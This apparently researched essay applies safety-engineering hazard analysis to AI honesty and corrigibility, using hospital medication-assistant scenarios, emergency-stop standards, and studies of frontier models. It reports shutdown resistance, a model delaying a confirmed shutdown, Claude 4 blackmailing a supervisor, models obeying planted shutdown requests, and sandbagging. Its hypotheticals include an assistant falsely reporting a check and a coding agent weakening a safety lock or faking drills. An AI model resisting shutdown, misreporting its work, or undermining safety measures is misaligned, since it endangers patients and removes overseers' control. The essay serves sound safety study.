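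The developer would have to defend four claims, in this order:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by playing differently.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share of mistakes below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

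Honesty links the training to the harm. Buhl and colleagues define honesty here as giving correct answers, which is stricter than the MASK definition because a sincere mistake counts against the system. They suggest later work might aim for honesty alone.

The argument tolerates errors, and it assumes that each one is as damaging as possible. It also assumes that sabotage takes a certain number of bad actions, Z, in a single run. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and its error rate, ε, is 1%, it makes about 10 errors, which is well below a Z of 50. But if a single error is enough for sabotage, ε would have to be about 0.001% for only one run in 100 to go wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit the argument to "low-stakes" settings, where a few mistakes can do only a little harm. This excludes hospitals, where one false report can kill a patient.

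Errors that cluster together would also invalidate the calculation. An agent that gets everything right in 99 runs and everything wrong in the hundredth still has an average error rate of 1%. The company retrains the agent as it works, partly to prevent this, but retraining helps only if the debates catch the errors in time.

Buhl and colleagues are open about how much remains unproven:

- The agent might avoid trying certain winning strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. Nobody yet has a robust way to rule this out, and they call it a major gap.
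- A debater might win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find with the computing power available. They are optimistic that a new form of debate prevents this, but it works only if small changes in the probabilities do not change the result, and they leave the evidence for that blank.
- The human judgements that the judge model imitates must not be wrong in systematic ways.
- Honest answers to questions must carry over into good conduct during research, and how far they do is an open question.

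They also note that debate might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

The sketch supplies only part of the five links of a trace. It names a harm of a kind, but a sabotaged paper is not an injury, so someone would have to continue the path, perhaps to a dangerous model that the company released because of a false safety result. The requirement is correct answers, and there is a place for an integrity target, ε, but no number for it yet. Most of the evidence is missing. The sketch still goes much further than saying that the model should be honest, because it specifies how much dishonesty would be too much and why.

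### An interaction check that never ran

The trace is more complete for the hospital's medication assistant. Suppose the assistant must send each patient's list of medicines to a separate program that checks for dangerous interactions. A patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and a doctor prescribes an antifungal drug that slows the body's removal of warfarin. The connection to the program fails, but the assistant writes "interaction check complete, no problems found". The nurse releases the order, and the patient bleeds internally.

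Say that the connection fails for one in 100 of the hospital's 50,000 orders a year, which makes 500, and that 10 of those 500 contain a dangerous interaction. If the assistant admits that no check took place, a pharmacist does one by hand and catches the problem. If it reports a clean check, the reassured nurse misses half of the dangerous orders. The hospital still tolerates one release in ten years, so the share p of failed checks that the assistant may report as complete is given by

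10 × p × 0.5 ≤ 0.1, so p ≤ 0.02

A model that rarely gives false accounts of its work overall could still miss this target badly, because a low average can hide a high rate in the cases that matter. Mythos 5.1 gave a false account of its work in 0.18% of its training episodes. At that rate, the assistant would give a false account on 90 orders a year. If all 90 were among the 500 failed checks, where the incentive to misreport arises, p would be 0.18, nine times the limit. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether the rate from training would carry over to a hospital.

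The hospital can, however, verify the check without relying on the assistant's word. The interaction program can write its own log, which the assistant must not be able to write to. The ordering software can then report a check only if the log records one, and it locks the order until it finds that entry. The software also has to compare the medicines in the entry with those in the patient's record, because the assistant could have run a real check but left out the warfarin.

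| Link | For the interaction check |
|---|---|
| A named harm | A patient on warfarin bleeds internally |
| A causal path to it | The connection fails, the assistant reports a clean check, and the nurse releases the order |
| A checkable requirement | The ordering software reports a check, and unlocks the order, only if the log records one for the patient's current medicines |
| An integrity target | The lock fails for at most one in 50 orders whose check did not run |
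| Evidence | A code review, tests with the connection cut or the list incomplete, and regular comparison of released orders with the log |

About 150 varied tests without a failure would support the target at 95% confidence, if they represent the ways a check can fail in practice. Because of the lock, pharmacists also have to check about ten extra orders a week by hand, nearly all of which will turn out to be safe, and some patients will get their medicine late.

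### Tracing honesty or replacing it

The requirement in the table is narrower than honesty. An assistant could meet it and still lie about why it approved a dose, or leave a worrying kidney result out of its explanation. Its note could even still contain the false sentence about the interaction check, but that sentence would no longer be enough to release the order.

An honest assistant could also violate the requirement if the hospital relied on the assistant to enforce it, because the hazard depends on whether the assistant's report is true, not on whether it is sincere. If a connection fault returns a message that the check succeeded when it never ran, the assistant passes the message on in good faith, and the patient bleeds just as before. Conversely, an assistant might dishonestly claim that the check ran, with no sign that it had, but the patient is safe if the check happened to finish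 in the background.

For this hazard, the trace replaces honesty with a requirement that is easier to enforce. An engineer would count that as a success, since the aim was to protect the patient. It is less useful to someone who hoped to show that training a more honest model makes the hospital safer by a known amount. The debate sketch makes a similar substitution by defining honesty as correct answers, though the model itself must still meet that requirement.

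A model's report can be replaced only where something outside the model records the same fact. A log can show that a check ran, but not whether the assistant approved a dose because the patient's kidney function was stable, as it wrote in its note, or because the doctor usually gets annoyed when an order is held. The hospital can avoid relying on such explanations by not using them to decide whether to release an order. An AI company that uses an agent for research has less choice, because checking every claim independently might take as long as doing the research again.

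In that setting, there is a reasonable case for keeping honesty itself in the safety argument. A model that misreports one check may misreport others, so ten reassuring reports from the same model are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Safety engineers already look for causes that can defeat several barriers at once, and dishonesty could be one of them. To trace it, the developer would have to list the safety claims that depend on the model's reports and work out what happens if those reports are false together. That list can be short for the hospital assistant, but for a research agent it may include almost everything the agent writes.

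## Can corrigibility be traced to specific harms?

The emergency stop button on a factory machine is a rough counterpart to corrigibility, since both let a person interrupt a system that is doing something wrong. But the button is part of the equipment around the machine, while corrigibility is a disposition of the model the person is trying to stop.

### The emergency stop

ISO 13850:2015, *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function — Principles for design*, defines an emergency stop as a function started by a single human action and meant to avert or reduce hazards to people or damage to the machine or its work. The stop must be available at all times and override every other operation without impairing other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. The machine must then stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not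 restart it.

The stop must also not create additional hazards, and a worker must be able to use it without first considering its effects. Someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a press has no time to work out what the press will do next, so the designers must do so in advance.

Part of that work is choosing how the machine stops. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, which a JVL motor manual describes. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop and then cuts it, which might suit a heavy saw blade that needs power to brake. Category 2 leaves the power on after the stop, and may not be used for emergency shutdown, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor. The choice depends on a risk assessment of the machine.

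Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop can supplement guards and other safety functions but cannot replace them. By the same reasoning, a developer who could always stop a model would still have to prevent the harm it might do before anyone noticed.

### Why engineers keep the stop separate

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 normally keep a safety function independent of the equipment it protects and that equipment's ordinary controls. Suppose a faulty controller swings a robot arm the wrong way once in ten years, and a separate stop fails one time in 100 when it is needed. The arm then swings the wrong way without being stopped once in 1,000 years. If the stop command instead passes through the same controller, and half of the faults that move the arm also block the command, this happens once in 20 years.

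A stop that relies on a model's corrigibility has the same weakness. People mostly want to stop a model when it is behaving badly, and the cause of the bad behaviour may also make it ignore an instruction to stop. For example, a model that puts finishing its task above everything else might both skip a safety check and carry on when told to stop.

A functional safety standard would therefore place the stop mechanism outside the model. For example, the Bureau of Indian Standards text on AI in safety systems includes a supervision function that uses constraints to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits.

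### What the theory of corrigibility assumes

Nate Soares and colleagues set out the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015). According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they wanted agents that tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not deceive or manipulate their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct them as the agents change. Corrigibility covers much more than an emergency stop does, since an emergency stop doesn't help anyone alter a machine and can't repair itself.

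In theory, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Elliott Thornley proved a version of this in 2024. In his theorem, the agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press less or more likely. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 4, and people will press the button half the time if the agent leaves it alone. Leaving it alone is worth 7 on average. Reducing the chance of a press to 10% is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so the agent interferes. If it valued being off more than staying on, it would try to get itself shut down.

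One of the theorem's six assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad replies that this describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would also care whether it had ignored one. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to.

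In an earlier model, the Off-Switch Game (2017), a robot accepts being switched off because the user's request is evidence that its action would be bad for the user. For example, the robot might think there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting without permission then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the user knows which is true and blocks the action when it is bad, letting the user decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot accepts the off switch.

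If the robot is wrongly certain that the action is worth 10, and thinks users block good actions by mistake 5% of the time, it values letting the user decide at only 9.5, so it goes ahead. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original result applies only to an agent that is already trying to serve its user. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that even such agents can ignore a shutdown command when their model of what people want is wrong. As with the robot arm, the error that makes the stop necessary also disables it.

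Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) reach a pessimistic result from a different starting point. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. They construct an unfamiliar situation where the agent can either shut down or choose among many states that it can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, most of the possible rewards favour one of those states over shutting down. Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible, because current models carry lessons over to new cases. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either. That seems right in most cases, but the CoinRun agent that ignored the moved coin shows that a model can also carry over the wrong lesson.

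Attempts to design a corrigible agent have had mixed results. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses five criteria from Soares and colleagues. It proves that no single reward function of the standard kind can meet all five in every environment of a broad class, which includes environments that allow reward tampering. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), by Koen Holtman, describes an agent that meets six such criteria, but only under stated conditions that include some physical design measures.

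Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. In a small game, an ordinary agent takes extra time to collect two coins, while Thornley's agent does so only about half the time.

These results describe conditions under which an agent would accept shutdown, but none of them gives a probability of failure on demand. Nobody has a reliable way to check that a trained language model meets those conditions.

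### What shutdown experiments measure

Experiments can at least measure how often a model resists being shut down. Thorstad summarises the best-known one, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

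Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when the instruction took priority over all others.

Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that unclear instructions explained much of this resistance. It disappeared in the three models they tested when the researchers specified exactly how to shut down, or explained that a more capable system would replace the model. Thorstad adds that no significant harm was at stake, and that the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

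This is a good reply to anyone who reads the results as a drive for self-preservation. It is less reassuring for a hazard analyst, because a failure to stop is a failure whatever its cause. A stop that works only with careful wording or an explanation also falls far short of one that needs only a single human action.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) removed some of the ambiguity. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recorded work on programming tasks and let the models check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, with six kinds of request at different points in the work. Overall, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one programming benchmark, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% of tests using recorded conversations with real developers.

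They also ran some tests without signatures, and others with a shutdown request planted in data the model was reading, where the right response was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the most failures.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
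| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests but almost never fell for a planted one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did roughly the opposite. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be suspicion, which is often sensible. But suspicion can't explain every case, because 60.8% of the failures in the developers' conversations came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. Kimi K3 once confirmed a request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

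The failure rate also depends on the kind of request. Qwen failed to stop in 6.1% of tests on the developers' conversations, but in 18.2% when the request was simply to stop now, which is probably how an operator would word it in an emergency.

These figures still don't measure how often a real shutdown would fail. Biyani and colleagues recorded the model's replies and blocked any commands it proposed, so no process ended when a model agreed to stop. The tests also can't detect a model that persuades its operator never to request a shutdown. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and tried to blackmail the supervisor into cancelling.

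### Stopping a job from outside

A stop mechanism outside the model is much easier to specify. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it controls its models from training to release. A central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

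OpenAI had a recent reason to want such a system. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

A tester can check the limit with a clock, without knowing anything about the model's dispositions, as long as the model can't interfere with the system that stops it. The 35-second limit has the same form as the 500-millisecond limit for a high-pressure trip. To complete the trace, somebody would have to derive the 35 seconds from a particular harm and specify how often the system may miss the limit. An agent that sends ten commands a second can send 350 in that time. This hardly matters if the commands edit a draft, but 35 seconds may be far too long if they open valves.

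Stopping the output also doesn't undo what the agent has already sent.

### When stopping is dangerous

Some systems, like NASA's thrust-steered aircraft, can be more dangerous stopped than running, and ISO 13850 exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Similarly, if someone stops an AI agent halfway through moving patient records between two databases, some records may arrive without allergy information.

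*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a 2023 corrigibility proposal by Carey and Everitt, under which an agent should shut down when asked, keep people informed enough to ask when it would help, and ensure that the shutdown causes no harm. The last condition closely matches ISO's rule against additional hazards. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that the proposal rules out agents that eventually shut down but first resist or improperly influence the decision.

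An agent responsible for stopping safely has a ready excuse to delay, as Kimi K3 had with its unsubmitted fix. A Category 1 stop avoids this problem. The hospital could give the record-moving agent 30 seconds to finish the current patient's record, then revoke its access regardless of its reply. The designers set this limit beforehand, so the agent's judgement affects only how orderly the stop is.

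### Obeying the wrong person

Another objection is that a model that accepts correction from anyone will accept it from an attacker. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests, which shows that this can happen. Signatures help, but they take time and can fail, and the person with the key may be unavailable in an emergency.

Machine designers largely avoid this trade-off. Under ISO 13850, designers guard against accidental presses, for instance with a shroud around the button, but anyone within reach can still stop the machine. This is reasonable because designers have made stopping safe, so a malicious press usually only interrupts production. Restarting the machine takes a separate, deliberate act.

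Corrigibility also covers changes to the model's behaviour, which are far more dangerous than halting it if an attacker makes them. An attacker could poison patients by changing the medication assistant's dose limits, whereas halting it would delay some medicines. The hospital could reasonably let any nurse halt the assistant but require two named pharmacists to restart it or change its limits.

This doesn't help against a controller with proper authority and bad intentions, such as an owner who orders the limits removed, because a perfectly corrigible model would comply. The analyst has to record that case as a separate hazard and control it another way, for instance with the conventional dose-checking program under someone else's authority.

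### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 adds

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is a technical specification on how people take control of AI systems. It covers how to observe a system's state, move it to another state, transfer control, and test that all of this works. The late 2023 draft is mainly guidance by its own description, but it also contains general requirements, further requirements for systems that keep learning, and a set of controllability levels.

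In the draft, a controller acts on a system through "control points", which are parts of the system's interface, such as a switch or a subsystem that receives signals. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model would resist control. The controller is an authorised person or another external agent. By design, the draft doesn't specify who that should be, so it doesn't solve the problem of the malicious owner. The specification is written for any organisation that develops or uses AI, so the deployer still has to identify the hazard.

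The draft requires more of a safe state than tolerable risk. The state must neither have nor lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and an uncertain state counts as unsafe. By that definition, switching off the medication assistant doesn't make the hospital safe while nobody knows which of the assistant's orders are still on their way to patients.

### A halted assistant and a full queue

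Suppose a change to the hospital's records system makes it send patients' weights in pounds, but the prescribing software and the assistant both read them as kilograms. A 70-kilogram patient now appears to weigh 154 kilograms, so the software calculates an infusion of heparin, a blood thinner, at 2.2 times the right dose. The assistant approves the dose, and so does the separate dose-checking program, because its fixed maximum has to allow for very heavy patients.

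A few hours later a pharmacist notices the weights and halts the assistant, which stops immediately. But the orders it has already approved are still in the queue, each with a note that the dose is fine. Nurses keep releasing them, and a patient bleeds internally. The assistant was fully corrigible, but the halt covered only the assistant. The queue was outside the halt's "span of control", the ISO 13850 term for the section of machinery that a stop device controls.

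At 50,000 orders a year, about 45 would be in the queue if each waited eight hours. Say that eight of them are dangerous, that a pharmacist has to halt the assistant once in two years, and that nurses reassured by the notes miss half of the dangerous orders. The hospital still tolerates one release in ten years. If the halt is also supposed to lock the queue, the probability p that the lock fails is given by

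0.5 × 8 × p × 0.5 ≤ 0.1, so p ≤ 0.05

| Link | For the halted assistant |
|---|---|
| A named harm | A patient bleeds internally after an overdose of heparin |
| A causal path to it | The weights arrive in the wrong unit, the assistant passes the doses, a pharmacist halts it, and nurses release the orders already in the queue |
| A checkable requirement | Within ten seconds of a halt, the ordering software locks every unreleased order the assistant has approved, rejects any new approvals from it, and keeps each order locked until a pharmacist has checked it |
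| An integrity target | The lock fails on at most one halt in 20, in the SIL 1 band |
| Evidence | A code review, about 60 varied drills without a failure, and a comparison of released orders with the log after every real halt |

Sixty drills support the target at 95% confidence if they resemble real halts. Some should take place during a medicine round, when nurses release many orders at once.

The designers must plan for late doses of insulin so that the pharmacist doesn't have to weigh them up before pressing the button. The software could put urgent orders at the top of the list and call in a second pharmacist. At three minutes an order, two pharmacists would need a little over an hour to check all 45 orders. Restarting the assistant must not unlock the orders. The lock can't bring back doses that nurses have already released, so somebody has to phone the wards about the patients those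 doses were for.

This trace is complete without a corrigible model. If the assistant ignored the halt and kept approving orders, the ordering software would reject them.

### Where the disposition still matters

The lock works because the assistant can't change the ordering software. Suppose the hospital also uses an AI coding agent to maintain that software and has told it to make orders reach the wards faster. The agent notices that the lock causes delays, so it weakens the lock. The next halt leaves the queue open, and the agent's failure to preserve a safety measure is on the causal path to the bleeding patient. Soares and colleagues' conditions about repairing safety measures and keeping people in control apply directly to this case, although nobody has told the agent to shut down.

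The hospital can keep the lock's code out of the agent's reach, or require a person to approve every change to it. An AI company whose agents help build its own infrastructure has more to protect, possibly including the system that stops those agents. The more of that infrastructure the agents can change, the less independent the stopping system is of them. A reviewer may also miss a small change that looks like an ordinary repair.

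People also have to know that they should press the button. The pharmacist halted the assistant after seeing the wrong weights, but would have been less likely to notice them if the assistant had hidden them. Carey and Everitt's condition that people be kept informed covers this failure, and so does honesty. Monitoring outside the model can partly replace these properties, but only for events that someone has thought to monitor.

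For the coding agent, an analyst can name a harm and a causal path, and can turn part of the disposition into a checkable requirement, such as making no unapproved changes to the lock. The target is harder to set. The lock is allowed to fail on one halt in 20 for any reason, and the agent's share of those failures depends on how often it weakens the lock and how long the damage goes unnoticed. Regular drills limit that time. With weekly drills, even an agent that disabled the lock completely would leave the hospital exposed for about a week at most, unless it also falsified the drill or restored the lock just for the test. Some AI rules treat loss of control as a risk in its own right, and that would include an agent that did either of those things. Under IEC 61508, the analyst would still have to trace how the agent's actions could harm the patient.

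## What has hazard analysis of general-purpose models found?

Each of the hospital's traces began with an accident someone had already imagined, such as a change of unit or a check that never ran, but hazard analysis is supposed to find unforeseen ones. Several groups have tried it on general-purpose models, and their findings depended a lot on their methods' assumptions.

### What each method takes for granted

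| Method | Where the analyst starts | What the analyst must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) | Each component and the ways it can fail | The components and their failure modes |
| Fault tree analysis | One unwanted "top event", traced back to its causes | The event, and how its causes combine |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A deviation from normal operation, such as "more" pressure | What each part of the process is meant to do |
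| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | The actions by which people or software control a process | Who controls what, and what feedback they get |

FMEA and fault trees suit equipment that can be divided into parts. For a power grid, an analyst can look up how often generators, lines and transformers fail, and combine the figures. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that neural networks don't divide up in this way. A fault tree could still start from the release of an overdose in the hospital and treat the assistant as a single part. But fault trees assume a clear triggering event, as Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, and a problem that builds up gradually may not have one. HAZOP needs a clear design intent, which a general-purpose model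 lacks until someone gives it a specific use.

STPA focuses less on parts. The analyst draws the control structure, then considers whether each control action could be dangerous if it is omitted, taken, taken at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or continued too long. For example, the hospital assistant, which can hold orders, might fail to hold an unsuitable dose, hold a correct and urgent dose of insulin, hold an order only after a nurse has released it, or lift the hold before a pharmacist has looked at the order. The analyst can turn each of these unsafe control actions into a requirement.

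An alignment property can enter at the next step, when the analyst asks why the assistant would fail to hold an unsuitable dose. It may have learned to pass whatever doctors want. STPA can therefore include a disposition among the causes of an unsafe action. But it doesn't estimate how likely any unsafe action is, so the hospital would need another method to set an integrity target.

Researchers have also extended STPA to trained models. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds the development process to the control structure, so that an analyst can trace a hazard back to the training data. It also models the layers of the network to look for root causes. The researchers tried this on an automatic braking system, which performs a single task. They noted that, without a systematic review, it was unclear how well existing extensions of STPA worked or how widely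 they applied.

### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

Codex was an early OpenAI model that wrote computer code. OpenAI published some findings from a hazard analysis of it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), partly to encourage other developers to do the same. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) then described the method. Its lead author, Heidy Khlaaf, argued a year later that developers confuse alignment with safety.

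Khlaaf and colleagues tested what Codex could do before looking for its hazards, because analysts normally start out knowing a system's capabilities and nobody knew Codex's. Codex handled two or three related variables well but struggled with four or more, and it failed to write correct code for processes that run at the same time. The researchers then looked for hazards from six kinds of source, including applications, alignment, system design and economic effects, and rated each hazard's severity from 1 to 4.

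| Severity | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", loss of the system, or irreversible and significant environmental damage |
| 2, critical | Permanent partial disability; injury, incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; a consequential error affecting many people; or reversible but significant environmental damage |
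| 3, major | Injury or consequential error affecting a few people, or reversible and moderate environmental damage |
| 4, minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm, or minimal environmental damage |

This covers much more than the IEC definition of harm, but the scale has a flaw. Its definition of "direct harm" includes emotional injury, denial of important services and infringement of human rights, so if read literally, it makes an abusive message that upsets one person as catastrophic as a death. The treatment of false statements is more useful. Misinformation counts only if it leads to harm, so a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating is not a concern. The MASK honesty score does not distinguish false statements that lead to harm from those that don't.

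Khlaaf and colleagues also gave each hazard a letter for its probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They had too little data to calculate probabilities, so they judged them using the capability tests. The number and letter together determine what the developer should do. The researchers published three sample hazards.

| Hazard | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Codex helps somebody build a weapon or aerospace system | 1E, acceptable with management review | 3E, acceptable with management review |
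| Codex writes code that disadvantages some groups of people | 2B, unacceptable | 2C, undesirable, for senior managers to decide |
| Codex adds more bugs when a programmer's code already contains one | 2B, unacceptable | 2C, undesirable, for senior managers to decide |

The third row falls under alignment, which Khlaaf and colleagues interpret as how closely the model's behaviour matches the user's intentions. The programmer wants working code, but Codex continues the faulty pattern it has been shown. The resulting program can be insecure and expose its users' private data. The analysis therefore traces an alignment failure to a loss of security and privacy, though it would take a further step for that loss to lead to an injury.

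The controls are software that scans code for security flaws, training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. Only the training acts on the model itself, and its stated purpose is narrower than making the model care about what the programmer wants. The table lists red teaming and "human evaluation to gauge alignment outcomes" as ways to verify the controls, but gives no pass mark. The analysis therefore treats alignment as a source of a hazard without turning it into a requirement that can be checked.

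The change from B to C also matters because at 2B the developer is supposed to stop operations and fix the problem at once, while at 2C senior managers may accept the risk. Yet Khlaaf and colleagues call it an open question how much any of the controls reduces the risk, so the decision to continue could rest on an improvement that nobody had measured.

The first row would also be out of date now. Its E rating depended on Codex being able to write only small, tightly specified programs, and Khlaaf and colleagues expected the risk to rise as models advanced. Coding agents now change and run software as well as suggest it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classifies their failures using 185 research papers and 547 problems reported on GitHub. This is better evidence than a forecast, but reported problems don't give the failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

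That study's most severe category includes deleting 3,000 lines of working code and wasting $2,400 of cloud computing. The Codex scale's top category includes death. A developer who merged the two lists by their scores would rate those losses as severely as a death.

### Image generators and the companies that build them

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani et al., 2022) examines whether established methods could find social and ethical risks in machine learning. It reports practitioners' views on two of these methods, FMEA and STPA. The practitioners particularly valued STPA for starting with harms and for mapping complicated systems.

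In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), the researchers then applied both methods to text-to-image models used in creative work. They found that STPA gave them a more structured way to look for sources of harm. It also helped them identify hazards from the context, such as how a company organises development and builds the model into a product. FMEA scores what can go wrong at each step of a system or process, so it is easier to miss a hazard that depends on how the steps fit together.

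*From Silos to Systems* (2024) presents PHASE, a hazard analysis method centred on the process of building and using an AI system. It identifies hazards and the points in that process where someone could control them. Its reported advantages mostly concern companies and products rather than the model's own dispositions, and none amounts to a requirement that the model be honest, corrigible or robust. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a hypothetical AI company and found that hazards also arose from governance and everyday operating practice.

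Dispositions may still matter despite this, because an analyst who draws a company's control structure will mostly find problems with who decides what and who tells whom. The model is only one part of that structure, and the analyst can use STPA to identify what it must not do without determining why it might do it.

### Probabilities for unfamiliar failures

Probabilistic risk assessment combines the likelihood of accidents with their severity, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how often a reactor core might be damaged. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the classical version assumes analysts can broadly identify failure modes in advance. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the method for general-purpose AI, where that assumption is doubtful.

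In this method, assessors start with features of the model. A taxonomy divides these into capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, and "affordances", such as access to tools. A fourth category covers the people, institutions and ecosystems that could be harmed. For each feature, assessors imagine the highest level plausible for that system, hold the rest fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They then trace a path from the feature to the harm, estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record their reasoning. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

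Assessors also consider competence and incompetence separately as sources of harm. The hospital assistant causes harm through incompetence when it mistakes pounds for kilograms. It would cause harm through competence if it learned to predict which pharmacist will approve a bad dose. Robustness tests mostly check for incompetence. Wisakanto and colleagues think harmful competence is harder to assess and likely to do more damage. They list strategic deception, in which a system learns to misrepresent its abilities or intentions, among the hazards that come from inside a model.

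This includes honesty in the analysis from the start, unlike the Codex table. But the result is a risk estimate, so someone still has to compare it with a tolerable risk and write a requirement. Wisakanto and colleagues intend the report card to inform that decision, along with other evidence and acceptance criteria.

The broad bands can still be useful, because a safety integrity level (SIL) also covers a factor of ten. But the uncertainty grows when several such estimates have to be multiplied. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% to 10% chance that a model hides a dangerous ability, a 1% to 10% chance that testers then miss it, and a 1% to 10% chance that somebody is hurt as a result. The combined chance is anywhere between one in a million and one in a thousand, a range that spans three SILs.

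Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately chose breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to a precise answer to the wrong one. That is sensible for deciding which dangers to study first, but an engineer specifying a protective function needs a narrower range.

### Deceptive alignment as a hazardous event

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York sketch a safety argument whose top claim is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. They support this claim by arguing that the developer has controlled two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, and capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The argument covers each event during development, during deployment and after deployment. The evidence comes from published research rather than from assessing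 a particular model.

Considering hazards throughout development is an improvement. The York researchers criticise many earlier safety cases for AI for mainly justifying the release of a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because its designers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. By the same reasoning, a hazard analysis should influence how a developer trains a model, while the developer can still remove hazards.

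The paper's classification is weaker. The paper cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines "hazard" and "hazardous event" in almost the same way as IEC 61508. By those definitions, deceptive alignment is a hazard because it is a potential source of harm, but it is not an event. The main text calls it a hazardous event, although the caption to one diagram calls it a hazard. Weapons capability has the same problem, since a model can have the capability for years without anyone using it.

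| Label in the safety argument | What it is under Guide 51 | An event that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | A potential source of harm | A developer gives the model control of equipment because it behaved well only while being tested |
| CBRN capabilities | A potential source of harm | The model gives a malicious user real help towards a weapon |

The events in the last column are invented, but they are useful because someone can count them and ask what would prevent each one. A requirement to "control deceptive alignment" doesn't tell an engineer what triggers the hazard or how often it occurs.

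The York researchers raise a similar question about goal misspecification, where developers give a system the wrong objective. They regard it as a well-established hazard and ask whether it becomes a hazardous event when the damage reaches billions of dollars, when somebody could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming. They argue that the literature on AI safety cases has no consistent answer. One influential paper in that literature, for example, counts only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

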